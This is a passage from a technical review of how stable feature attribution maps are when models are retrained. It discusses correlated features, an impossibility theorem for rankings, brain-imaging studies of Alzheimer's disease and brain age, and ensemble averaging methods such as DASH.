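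Some attribution methods add randomness of their own. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (preprint, May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads measured this for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a random sample of background cases. They used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a standard dataset of 30 cell nucleus measurements for each of 569 samples, and called a pair of features unstable if their order reversed in more than 10 percent of comparisons. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, 11 percent of the 435 pairs were unstable with 50 background cases and 4 percent with 200. When they trained 20 networks instead, 87 percent were unstable. Using more background cases is therefore an easy way to reduce instability, but in this example differences between the trained networks caused most of it.

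### Two features that can replace each other

Retraining can change a map a great deal without changing the predictions, because features are often correlated. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the outcome is

y = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance 1. The best model uses both features equally and has an expected squared error of 1. A model that predicts y = x₁ is off by an additional half of x₁ − x₂. That difference has a variance of 2·(1 − 0.98) = 0.04, so the expected error rises by a quarter of this, to 1.01. The model y = x₂ has the same error. A test set of a few hundred people couldn't reliably distinguish the three models.

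The three models have different attribution maps. For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 2, Gradient × Input returns (1, 1) for the balanced model, (2, 0) for the model that uses only x₁, and (0, 2) for the model that uses only x₂. Each map correctly describes its model, but the maps agree only on the total attribution of 2.

Training by gradient descent leaves the split between the two features largely to chance. The error depends strongly on the sum of the two weights and hardly at all on their difference. In this example, the error surface curves 99 times as sharply along the sum as along the difference (1.98/0.02), so gradient descent corrects the sum quickly and the difference slowly. If training stops once the predictions stop improving, the difference is still close to its random starting value, which therefore largely determines how the map splits credit between the features.

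Training until the weights reach their optimum removes the influence of the starting values, but the optimum changes with the training data. For linear models, Caraker and colleagues give a lower bound of 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)) on the variance of the estimated difference between two features' weights, where n is the number of people in the training data, ρ is the correlation between the features and σ² is the noise variance. At ρ = 0.98, this bound is 50 times its value for uncorrelated features, so 10,000 people determine the split of credit about as precisely as 200 people would if the features were uncorrelated.

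Other kinds of model divide the credit differently. Gradient-boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, are added one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, whichever one the first tree uses explains most of what they share, so later trees gain less from using the other. For ρ = 0.9, Caraker and colleagues derive that the leading feature should appear in 5.3 times as many splits as each feature correlated with it. In their simulations the effect was present but much weaker, with a ratio of 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Random forests grow their trees independently, which evens out the credit within a single model.

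Brain scans contain many such pairs. Neighbouring voxels have nearly identical values, and a disease that shrinks the left hippocampus usually shrinks the right one too.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about ranking features when some are correlated. They rank features by a population map, which is each feature's importance to the whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a test set. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair without ties.

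The theorem's other premise is the Rashomon property: for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, some model gives more importance to j and another gives more to k. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must place one of the two features higher, say j. If it is also stable, it places j higher even for the model that relies more on k, so it isn't faithful to that model.

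The proof is valid, and the team verified it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Lean can't check whether the premises are true of real data. Most of the conclusion also follows directly from the Rashomon property, because no single ranking without ties can match two models that rank a pair in opposite orders. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often trained models produce such opposite rankings.

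According to the preprint, disagreement is inevitable for correlated features in any standard training pipeline. The argument for this is weaker than the theorem. It requires the two features to be interchangeable, so that swapping them would change neither the data distribution nor the behaviour of the training algorithm. Each order must then occur half the time. Real features are rarely interchangeable. Correlation also isn't strictly necessary, because two uncorrelated features with exactly equal effects would also change places between training samples. Correlation makes the estimates noisier, so that features with clearly different effects can change places too. In the linear example, a correlation of 0.98 makes the standard deviation of the difference about seven times as large.

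The preprint also claims that lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any positive correlation. This claim is too strong, because with unlimited data and a moderate penalty, lasso would keep both features in the example above and give them equal weights.

The team's results show that correlation alone isn't enough to make two features swap ranks often. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and the area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and they swapped ranks in 48 percent of comparisons between models. The average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and they swapped ranks in only 2 percent. The abstract describes the ranking of correlated pairs as a coin flip, but that is true only of the first pair.

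How often two features swap ranks depends on the gap in their importance relative to how much that gap varies between models. If the gap averages Δ and has a standard deviation of σ between models, then a share Φ(−Δ/σ) of models will rank the features in the wrong order, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the common values of two features differ by 1, and each has an independent model variance of 1, as in the table above. Then σ = √2, and 24 percent of models rank them in the wrong order. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. For gaps between 0.5σ and σ, it predicted an average flip rate of 22.7 percent, and they observed 22.9 percent. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40 percent, but they observed only 18 percent. Above about 2σ, there were almost no reversals.

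The team trained 50 XGBoost models on the same breast cancer training data with different random seeds, then computed SHAP values on one fixed test set to measure how much instability retraining causes. Of the 435 pairs, 102 (23 percent) were unstable. The number rose to 162 (37 percent) when each model had its own random split into training and test data. The team attributes the increase to the varying test sets, but a new split also changes the training data, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. The 23 percent is a cleaner measure of the effect of retraining because only the random seed differed.

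These rates may not hold for other data, because several of the 30 measurements describe the size of the same nuclei, which makes reversals more likely than in many datasets. Still, 77 percent of the pairs kept their order in at least nine of ten comparisons, so retraining preserved most of the ranking. A paper's claim about the single most important measurement would nevertheless be poorly supported if the order of the top two is unstable.

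### Retraining on the same scans

Several years before the theorem, researchers tested how retraining affects brain maps. These experiments, from 2019 to 2021, used networks that are small by current standards, so their accuracies and agreement scores are of historical interest. The designs still show which term of the variance formula each experiment measured.

Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained one network ten times to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They had 969 MRI scans from 344 people and set aside 30 patients and 30 healthy people for testing. Each run used the same settings and data split, but different starting weights and a different order of scans. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for patients and the accuracy for healthy people, ranged from 83 to 90 percent.

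Each run produced an average map of the correctly classified patients for each of four attribution methods. One of these methods, guided backpropagation, computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Only some of its average maps highlighted the hippocampus, and some showed a lot of relevance in the cerebellum. The next table gives the average L2 distance between runs, with each map scaled to a maximum of 1, and the average overlap of the top ten regions under three ways of scoring a region.

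| Method | L2 distance | Overlap, total relevance | Overlap, mean relevance | Overlap, patients relative to healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 3,102 | 73% | 69% | 46% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,930 | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| LRP | 2,241 | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Occlusion | 25,553 | 85% | 74% | 68% |

The almost perfect overlap for total relevance is little evidence about Alzheimer's disease, because it reflects the size of the regions. Large regions such as the cerebral white matter and the cerebellum collect the most relevance because they contain the most voxels, and their size is the same in every run. Mean relevance per voxel removes this advantage, and the overlap falls. The last column divides a region's relevance in patients by its relevance in healthy people. Of the three measures, this ratio relates most directly to the disease, and all four methods have their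 lowest overlap on it. Part of the drop may come from the division itself, since a ratio becomes erratic when healthy people have little relevance in a region.

The published overlaps probably include each run's perfect match with itself, which would make them somewhat too high. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which fits an average over a full ten-by-ten grid of runs but not an average over the 45 distinct pairs. Without the ten self-matches in that grid, the 46 percent for Gradient × Input would be about 40 percent.

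Whether a method should give similar results across runs depends on what the map is for. Eitel and Ritter conclude that methods that do so are "highly preferable", but if ten networks really use different parts of the brain, a faithful method should produce ten different maps. Guided backpropagation shows the risk of choosing a method for its stability. According to an analysis that Munroe and colleagues cite, its maps don't depend on the weights in the network's higher layers or on the labels used in training. Such a method will produce similar maps across runs partly because it doesn't detect changes in those layers.

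Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues separated the effect of the people from the effect of the model. They trained networks on maps of grey matter, the tissue that Alzheimer's disease destroys, from the North American ADNI study. Then they froze each network and searched for a mask that would make it classify patients as healthy when the grey matter inside the mask was raised to its maximum, as if the tissue had grown back. The search favoured small, smooth masks and used all correctly classified patients together, so it produced a population map directly, without averaging individual maps.

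To compare two masks, the team calculated how much of each mask lay in each of 120 brain regions and took the cosine similarity of the two lists.

| What changed | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The patients (ADNI or an Australian cohort), with the network fixed | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| The starting weights, with the training data fixed | 0.69 |
| The starting weights and the cross-validation fold | 0.65 |

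With the network fixed, patients from another continent produced nearly the same mask. Retraining the network on the same data changed the mask much more. This matches the variance formula, in which a large sample removes most of the person variance but a single model leaves all of the model variance. Changing the fold as well lowered the similarity only a little further, and the team concluded that the training data matter much less than the starting weights. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the folds' training sets overlap heavily and entirely separate sets might have lowered the similarity more.

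In a second test, the team applied one run's mask to the scans and gave the masked scans to the network from another run. That network still gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.82, whereas its own mask lowered the probability almost to zero. The differences between masks therefore weren't just an artefact of the search, because each network could work without the regions that another relied on.

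Despite this instability, the five regions that each mask covered most always included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the cortex next to it. The fusiform gyrus was among them in four of the five folds and the amygdala in three, while the thalamus and the putamen appeared in only one each. All five networks reached balanced accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90 on the test set. They apparently relied on the same part of the temporal lobe but weighted its structures differently, as one would expect if those structures shrink together.

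Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also report that the masks of two different patients under one network had an average similarity of 0.80, higher than the 0.69 for group masks from two training runs. They take this as a sign that retraining changes the masks more than switching patients does. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the single-patient masks used penalties 100 times as strong, which may have raised or lowered their similarity. The result for the two cohorts is better evidence for the same point.

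### Training on different people

In practice, another team's study would have new patients, new training data and a new network all at once. *Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* made this kind of comparison between the average Alzheimer's attention maps from its own patient database and from ADNI, using 273 brain regions. It took the correlation of 0.59, which Munroe and colleagues cite, as evidence of strong reproducibility.

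By the formula S/(S + V), a correlation of 0.59 means that about 59 percent of the variation between regions in each map is common to both, if both maps are equally noisy. The other 41 percent comes from the particular patients, scanners and network. That is enough agreement to trust the broad pattern, but regions with similar scores could easily swap ranks in a third database. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 41 percent would have arisen from another run on the same data.

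*Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (Abrol, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports more stable maps from a much larger dataset. The team used brain scans of 12,314 people without a diagnosed mental illness from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their network sorted people into ten groups by age and sex with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The team ran the training 20 times, each time drawing 10,000 people at random for training and 1,157 for testing. They then calculated each atlas region's share of the relevance in each run. For most regions, the 20 values fell within a narrow range, apart from a few outlying runs.

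The result is weaker evidence of stability than the paper's title suggests. Two random draws of 10,000 people from 12,314 share about 81 percent of their members, so the 20 networks trained on largely the same people. Abrol and colleagues also give no agreement score between runs. They do report a correlation of 0.92, but it compares two attribution methods, a gradient method and the occlusion of whole regions, after averaging each over all 20 repetitions. The methods therefore agree about the average network, but individual networks could still differ from one another. The team compared maps only at the largest training size, so the experiment can't show that the large sample made the maps stable. The same network might have produced similar ranges with 1,000 people.

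In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan and colleagues tested many more combinations of methods and tabular datasets. They split each dataset at random 100 times, trained models on each training part, and compared the resulting lists of important features. They covered 14 ways of scoring features, including LRP, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and the weights of linear models. Most combinations had low stability, though it was higher when the models predicted a number than when they predicted a category. On one genomic dataset, the importance scores from a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method stayed below 0.3. The most stable method changed from dataset to dataset, so a researcher can't choose one in advance and assume its ranking will hold.

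Gan and colleagues also asked whether more accurate models have more stable explanations. Within most datasets, the methods' accuracy was unrelated to their stability, and only two datasets showed a significant relation. Across datasets, no single method showed a significant relation after correction for the number of tests. On several datasets, the methods were about equally accurate but differed widely in stability. With so few datasets, the study could have missed a moderate relation. But the example of the two correlated features shows why the relation should be weak, since accuracy depends on the total weight a model gives the pair, while the ranking depends on how the model splits that weight.

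Very poor accuracy may still be a warning sign. In one of the exceptions, a dataset with 4,088 genes but only 71 samples, the neural networks predicted badly and the stability of their explanations was close to zero. If a network has found no signal, nothing keeps its ranking stable from one sample to the next.

### Why some studies found stable maps

The apparent contradiction between these experiments is smaller once we compare what each of them changed.

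| Experiment | People in the map | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's masks, one network on two cohorts | Different | Same | Cosine similarity 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Alzheimer's masks, retrained network | Mostly the same | Same | Cosine similarity 0.69 |
| Alzheimer's maps, ten runs | Mostly the same | Same | 46 to 97% overlap of the top ten regions |
| Age and sex, 20 repetitions | Mostly different | About 81% shared | Narrow ranges, no agreement score |
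| Alzheimer's attention maps, two databases | Different | Different | Correlation 0.59 |
| Tabular data, 100 splits | Partly different | Partly shared | Mostly low overlap |

The highest similarities between masks come from the only experiment that kept the network fixed. That experiment tested only the person term, which is small in any large sample, so it does not show what another team's network would highlight. A study that applies one trained model to several cohorts and finds the same map in each has passed this easier test.

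The attribution method explains some of the remaining differences. The mask search looks for the smallest set of voxels that changes the diagnosis. If either hippocampus alone is enough, the search favors including only one, so a slight change in the network can move the mask from one side to the other. LRP and gradient methods can assign relevance to both. This may be why retraining appears to change the maps more in the mask experiment than in Eitel and Ritter's LRP experiment, although the two experiments also used different measures and networks.

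The size of the features also affects agreement. Abrol and colleagues compared whole atlas regions, which raises agreement much as smoothing does. The tabular study compared individual columns, and only those at the top of each list.

The prediction task may also have helped Abrol and colleagues. Age and sex are related to differences in many parts of the brain, and 10,000 people provide a lot of evidence about them. Patients with Alzheimer's disease in ADNI mostly have memory problems and damage around the hippocampus, so a network can reach high accuracy using a few small structures that can largely substitute for one another. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues suggest that more training data might make their networks more consistent. The variance formula only partly supports this, because more data reduce the effect of the training set, but the effect of the starting weights can persist when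 training stops before the network has settled how much to rely on each of the correlated features.

None of the brain-imaging experiments varied the size of the training set while holding the task, the attribution method and the measure constant. A team could do this by drawing two separate training sets at each of three sizes (500, 1,000 and 5,000 people) from the UK Biobank, training ten networks on each set, and applying all of them to the same test subjects. Differences between maps from the same training set would show the effect of chance in training, and any additional difference between maps from two sets of equal size would show the effect of the training data.

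## Averaging over people, models and regions

Averaging over more people or more models makes a population map more stable. If the errors in the maps are independent, the variance formula gives the number of people and models a study needs for a given level of agreement.

### How many models a stable map needs

With S = 1, the previous section's formula for the expected correlation between two independently made maps, S/(S + V), becomes 1/(1 + V). With 400 people and the same variances as before (4 for people, 1 for models and 4 for the remainder), an average over k models has the variance

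V = 0.01 + 1/k + 0.01/k

| Models | V | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.212 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.052 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain from averaging over models comes from the first ten. With 400 people, reaching a correlation of 0.99 would take about 10,000 models, because differences between people already account for nearly all the variance that this correlation allows. With 4,000 people, 110 models would be enough. Recruiting more people therefore starts to help only after averaging has removed most of the variation between models.

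A researcher who doesn't know these variances can start from the correlation r between two maps that were each made with one model. If the sample is large, averaging k models per map should raise the correlation to

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a longer test would be. The Alzheimer's attention maps from two databases had a correlation of 0.59, so averaging 14 models per map should raise it to 0.95. But each model would need its own patients and training data, and neither database could supply enough for 14 models.

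Averaging over runs on a single training set helps much less. With the earlier split of the model variance (0.4 from the training set and 0.6 from the run), V = 0.41 + 0.61/k. Ten runs give an expected correlation of 0.68 with a map from another team's data, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.71.

The team could easily miss this. Suppose it trains 20 networks on its one dataset and compares the average map of ten with the average map of the other ten, using a separate group of 400 people for each. The expected correlation is 0.95, because both averages contain the same errors from the training set, and these raise the correlation just as real signal would. Errors from a shared scanner or shared hyperparameters have the same effect.

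The formula also assumes that all models vary around one common map. If half the networks rely on the hippocampus and half on the ventricles, their average will be very stable but may match none of them. It therefore helps to look at each network's map before averaging across networks. In *A deep learning model for brain age prediction*, the sample-averaged maps were similar for three of the four networks, while the fourth showed a more variable pattern, a difference that a single average over all four would have hidden.

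A high correlation over the whole map doesn't guarantee the order of two particular features. If their average gap is Δ and its standard deviation between models is σ, an average over k independent models puts them in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√k/σ). Caraker and colleagues turn this into a formula for the number of models needed to keep that probability below 5 percent:

k ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

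For the previous section's pair, with Δ = 1 and σ = √2, the formula gives six models. For a gap of 0.15σ, it gives 121. Two teams that each average the number of models the formula gives would still disagree about the order nearly 10 percent of the time, because either team could get it wrong.

Caraker and colleagues recommend estimating Δ and σ from a pilot of five models, which is too few for the pairs that matter most. With five models, the estimate of Δ/σ has a standard error of about 0.45, so a pair with a true ratio of 0.15 could easily appear to have a ratio of 0.6. The researcher would then train eight models instead of the 121 needed.

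### Two brain-age ensembles

Levakov, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *From a deep learning model back to the brain*, combined maps across both people and networks. They trained an ensemble of convolutional networks to predict age from T1-weighted (standard anatomical) MRI scans, with an average error of about 3.1 years. They combined the maps because maps of single images had turned out to be noisy and unreliable, according to the description of their published map collection.

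The team used SmoothGrad to make a map for each scan, then averaged the maps within each network before combining the networks. One file that Levakov uploaded to NeuroVault, an online archive of brain maps, is titled *mean n 100 FWHM4 net5*. This suggests an average over 100 people for the fifth network, smoothed with a kernel 4 millimetres wide at half its height. Averaging over people first gave the team one map per network, which they compared to see which regions the networks had in common. The order of averaging does not change a plain mean if every network explains the same people.

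Levakov and colleagues kept the top 1 percent of voxels in the combined map and examined clusters of more than 100 voxels. Most of the relevance lay in the ventricles and in the cisterns, which are fluid-filled spaces around the brain. The cluster rule removes isolated voxels, which are often noise, but it also removes any real structure of 100 voxels or fewer.

The team reports that combining maps made them much more replicable, and that agreement between samples of people rose with sample size. The formula predicts this rise even if the networks disagree with each other. With the variances used above, the maps of two separate groups of 100 people should have a correlation of 0.96 if both maps come from the same network, and 0.48 if they come from different networks. A hundred people are therefore enough to describe one network, but agreement between groups of people doesn't show that the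 ensemble has enough networks.

Hofmann and colleagues also used an ensemble, but they analysed the maps person by person. They started with 2,637 people scanned in a Leipzig health study and kept 2,016 after excluding those with strokes, brain tumours or other problems. They trained ten networks on each of three types of MRI scan. A linear model combined the ten predictions for each type, and another combined the three results into a final prediction, with an average error of 3.88 years. They made LRP maps for two of the three types, T1-weighted and FLAIR. FLAIR scans show white matter damage clearly.

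They made maps only for people in a test set, so no network was used to explain a scan it had been trained on. Each split reserved only a tenth of the people for testing, but 1,879 of the 2,016 have a T1 map, so the maps must come from networks trained on several different splits. This helps because averaging the maps over people also averages over some differences in training data, although the training sets overlap.

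In their 2022 study of these ensembles, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether visible white-matter damage received more relevance than other voxels that made the same brain look older. The damage was relevant to the FLAIR networks but accounted for only a fraction of the total relevance. The 2025 study extended this to other signs of ageing. For 1,855 people, the team summed the T1 relevance in each region and correlated it with the region's volume or thickness. The strongest correlation was 0.69, for the ventricles.

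The correlation shows that the ventricles receive more relevance in people whose ventricles are larger, whereas an average map can show only that the ventricles matter in general. But part of the 0.69 may arise simply because older people have both larger ventricles and more total relevance. By the conservation rule, the total relevance in a person's map rises with the predicted age, so older people would have more of it in every region if the networks spread relevance evenly over the brain.

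Significance tests on such maps are easy to pass with 1,855 people, because a correlation of about 0.08 remains significant even after correction for 68 regions. Like the usual error bars, the tests also treat the networks as fixed, so a small p-value doesn't account for how much a new ensemble might differ.

### How quickly a consensus settles

Caraker and colleagues measured how the stability of SHAP values averaged over independently trained models depends on the number of models. Their averaging method is called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe the full procedure in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. They train 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings and restrict each tree to a random 10 to 50 percent of the features, so that different models rely on different features from a correlated group. They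 keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, select up to 30 that use the features most differently, and average their SHAP values.

In their preprint on the impossibility theorem, Caraker and colleagues report simulations with 20 features in four correlated groups. Scores averaged over about 25 models varied by close to 1 percent of their mean. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so scores from a single model should vary by about 5 percent, and reducing the variation to 0.5 percent would take about 100 models.

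Even when scores vary by only 1 percent, the order of close pairs can remain uncertain. In the same simulations, features from the same group reportedly swapped ranks in less than 1 percent of comparisons at 25 models. In a second simulation in the preprint, the rate was 3 to 4 percent. Both rates are surprisingly low, because the simulated features within a group are interchangeable. If two features have equal average scores, Δ is zero, and either order remains equally likely however many models are averaged. The rates may be low because the models shared a simulated dataset in which one feature had a slight advantage by chance. Averaging would then settle the order for that dataset, but a new dataset could reverse it.

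The order of the closest pair in the breast cancer data stabilised much more slowly. The perimeter and the area of the largest nuclei swapped ranks in 45 percent of comparisons with one model, 45 percent with ten, 30 percent with 25 and none with 50. The zero is an artefact, because the team had trained only 50 models and every average over 50 used the same ones. With a gap of about 0.15σ, averaging over 50 new models would still give the wrong order about 14 percent of the time.

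The paper on first-mover bias also separates the effect of the data from the effect of training. It paired each of seven simulated datasets with each of seven random seeds, giving 49 importance rankings per method. For a single tuned model, the seed accounted for 41 percent of the total variation and the dataset for 38 percent. With DASH, seed variation fell by 86 percent. (The paper gives 60 percent, which is the drop in the seed's share of the total.) Dataset variation fell by only 31 percent and made up 74 percent of the remaining total, which fits the variance formula.

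The next table compares a single tuned model with DASH and with seed averaging, which retrains one model with different random seeds and averages the SHAP values. Stability is the average Spearman correlation between 50 repetitions. Each repetition used new data in the simulations, but on the real datasets every repetition used the same split and only the training changed.

| Data | Single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
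|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, uncorrelated | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Seed averaging provides most of the benefit on the real datasets and matches DASH on the linear simulation. DASH is clearly better on the breast cancer data, but its elaborate selection step contributes little, since a random choice from the same pool of models reached 0.919. DASH's advantage probably comes from varying the settings, because averaging over seeds doesn't remove the effect of using a single choice of settings.

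In the linear simulation, averaging raises the Spearman correlation only from 0.958 to 0.977, but it raises the overlap of the top five features from about 0.55 to 0.86 with DASH and 0.92 with seed averaging. The Spearman correlation therefore understates the benefit of averaging for most readers, who look only at the top of a ranking.

Averaging helps less when the models learn different functions. In the nonlinear simulation, one model may capture the square of a feature and another its interaction with a second feature. Their SHAP values then differ for reasons other than an arbitrary choice between correlated features. Caraker and colleagues suggest that this is why DASH gave almost no improvement in this simulation when correlations were low.

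### Averaging scores, predictions or ranks

A researcher could average the models' predictions and explain the result instead of averaging maps. For many methods, the two procedures give the same map. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the same is true of Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and exact Shapley values with fixed background data. Averaging the maps is usually better in these cases because it also shows how much the models differ. If an ensemble weights its members, as the linear models of Hofmann and colleagues do, the maps need the same weights.

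The two procedures can differ for classifiers. Suppose one network gives a patient a 50 percent probability of disease and a second gives 99 percent. The gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the underlying score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the first network and 0.0099 for the second. The first network therefore has about 25 times the weight of the second in the map of the averaged probability. Averaging the underlying scores instead of the probabilities avoids this.

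A feature's score for the averaged prediction can also differ from the average of its scores across models if the researcher takes absolute values before averaging. If two models give a feature +3 and −1 for the same person, its score for the averaged prediction is 1, while the average of the absolute values is 2. Caraker and colleagues average signed scores in the DASH paper on first-mover bias, whereas the other DASH paper averages absolute values. Teams that use DASH should state which version they mean.

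Each tree in a boosted model corrects the trees before it, so a single large boosted model does not average separate predictions. In the linear simulation with a correlation of 0.9, a single model with about 15,000 trees had a stability of 0.938, lower than the 0.958 of an ordinary tuned model. The DASH models, trained independently of one another with about the same total number of trees, reached 0.977. Caraker and colleagues see this result as a challenge to the advice to explain one large ensemble. It is a good reason not to rely on one boosted model, but it doesn't apply to an ensemble that averages separately trained models.

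Averaging ranks keeps a model with unusually large scores from dominating the result. Suppose region A scores 9, 1 and 1 in three models, and region B scores 2 in each. A has the higher average score, 3.7 to 2, but B has the better average rank because it scores higher in two of the three models. Both results are valid, because the average score measures how much relevance a region receives and the average rank reflects how often it outscores other regions.

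Rank averaging suits models whose scores have different scales, but so does dividing each map by its total, which also keeps the relative sizes of the scores. Like the Spearman correlation, rank averaging gives full weight to the noisy order of features near zero. It also uses the data less efficiently. With two features, it is a majority vote, and if the scores vary normally and the gap between the features is small, the vote needs about 57 percent more models than the mean to be equally reliable. Caraker and colleagues claim that no unbiased way of combining independent maps has a lower variance than the mean, but their proof works only for normally distributed scores. When the scores have heavy tails, a median or trimmed mean can have a lower variance.

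The consensus can also include a record of how much the runs disagree. In *XAI-REFINE* (September 2026), Qiao, Wu and colleagues predict age from functional connectivity, which measures how strongly activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They train the model with several random seeds, measure the same property of each run, such as how its prediction responds to a hippocampal connection, and combine the results. They keep each run's measurement alongside the consensus.

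The method gives each consensus finding a reproducibility score, the lowest of three values. Support measures how consistently the runs show the relation, coverage measures how broadly the researchers could test it, and stability measures how closely the runs agree. A finding with support of 0.9, coverage of 1.0 and stability of 0.6 scores 0.6, whereas the mean of 0.83 would hide the low stability. Each finding must also pass a separate test of whether it reflects what the model computes. Because the runs differ only in their random seeds, a high score shows stability only under retraining.

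The later steps of XAI-Refine compare the surviving findings with the literature and retrain the model to bring it closer to the published evidence. The retrained model will therefore partly reproduce published findings, so only the seed average from before retraining can be used as independent evidence.

### Coarser units

Adding up the scores of several features can stabilise a map without further training. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features, the three models divided the score differently between the features but gave the same total. The errors in the two scores are opposite, so adding the scores cancels them completely, whereas smoothing only reduces independent noise.

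Combining attribution scores within regions stabilizes a map only if the features that trade importance are in the same region. Most brain atlases treat the left and right hippocampus as separate regions, so a network that shifts its reliance from one side to the other changes both regional scores. Adding the two sides together would remove that instability. Researchers can define such groups by correlations in the data rather than by anatomical borders. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total for each correlated group and warning that the order within the group is unstable.

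*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, July 2026) compares fine and coarse units in networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. Each time a network chooses the next stop, an attribution map scores every feature of every customer. Afifi added up these scores by customer and by type of constraint, such as vehicle capacity, geometry or time windows. He trained six kinds of network with four random seeds each and compared the maps within each kind.

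With gradient maps, two runs had the same top customer in 50 to 52 percent of cases and the same top constraint type in 63 to 99 percent, depending on the kind of network. Part of the higher agreement on constraint type, the coarser unit, is due to chance, because random choices would agree about 2 percent of the time among 50 customers and 25 percent among four constraint types. After correcting for this, agreement is about 0.5 for customers and 0.5 to 0.98 for constraint types, so in the least stable networks the coarser units are no more stable.

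Even the highest agreement may be less informative than it seems. If a network relies most on capacity at nearly every step, two runs will agree on the top feature nearly every time, but that agreement won't explain why one decision differed from another. The same can happen with brain regions. In *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, the most relevant voxels for both convolutional networks lay mainly in and around the ventricles, the thalamus and the basal ganglia. This supports the claim that the networks use central parts of the brain to estimate age, but a ranking of regions can't show whether they use the same edge of the ventricles.

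Coarser units also hide detail, because positive and negative scores within a region cancel and small structures can disappear. Hofmann and colleagues wanted to test whether their networks used perivascular spaces, thin fluid-filled channels around blood vessels that become more common with age. An analysis of atlas regions couldn't have shown this. Each region would have mixed the channels with far more surrounding tissue, so the team located the channels in each person's scan and compared the relevance there with the average for the rest of the brain. LRP gives the channels themselves almost no relevance because fluid is dark in T1-weighted images, so the team also tested versions enlarged by one or two voxels. They found that the networks didn't use the channels consistently.

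A study can report both regional scores and a voxel map. The regional scores show which broad claims hold after retraining, and the voxel map adds detail, ideally with a measure of how much each voxel's attribution varies between runs.

### Averaging over attribution methods

Some researchers also average the maps that several attribution methods produce for one model. This can reduce noise if the methods are variants of the same calculation. For example, averaging Integrated Gradients over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one baseline. But averaging over methods doesn't reduce the variation between models, because all the methods explain the same model.

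The main objection is that the methods measure different things. In the investment example from the beginning, the gradient map and the map of contributions, each scaled to sum to 1, are (0.10, 0.90) and (0.91, 0.09), and their average is (0.50, 0.50). The average makes the two investments look equally important, even though the first contributes over ten times as much to the prediction and an extra dollar in the second adds almost ten times as much as one in the first.

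Tests of faithfulness don't necessarily show which method to prefer. Afifi removed the customers that each method ranked highest and measured how often the network changed its decision. The rates for three methods were within 0.02 of each other. But for one kind of network, the plain gradient put the most weight on capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients put the most on time windows. Averaging the two would hide this disagreement from readers.

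An average over attribution methods also includes any that fail. *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* applied seven methods to one brain-age network. Four of them, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, highlighted the ventricles, the hippocampal regions and the surface of the brain. The other three, including the plain gradient, highlighted only areas outside the brain. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because Gradient × Input scores any zero-valued background voxel as zero, whatever its gradient. Averaging all seven maps would dilute the four plausible ones with relevance from outside the brain. But keeping only those four because they look right would build the expected answer into the population map.

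## Finding and handling outlying maps

An outlying map is an attribution map that is far from most of the others under a stated distance measure. A single outlying map can noticeably shift a population map. A map with the usual pattern but ten times the usual scores is outlying by L2 distance but not by correlation. An outlying map isn't necessarily wrong, so researchers need to know why it differs before they decide how to handle it.

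### Why a map is outlying

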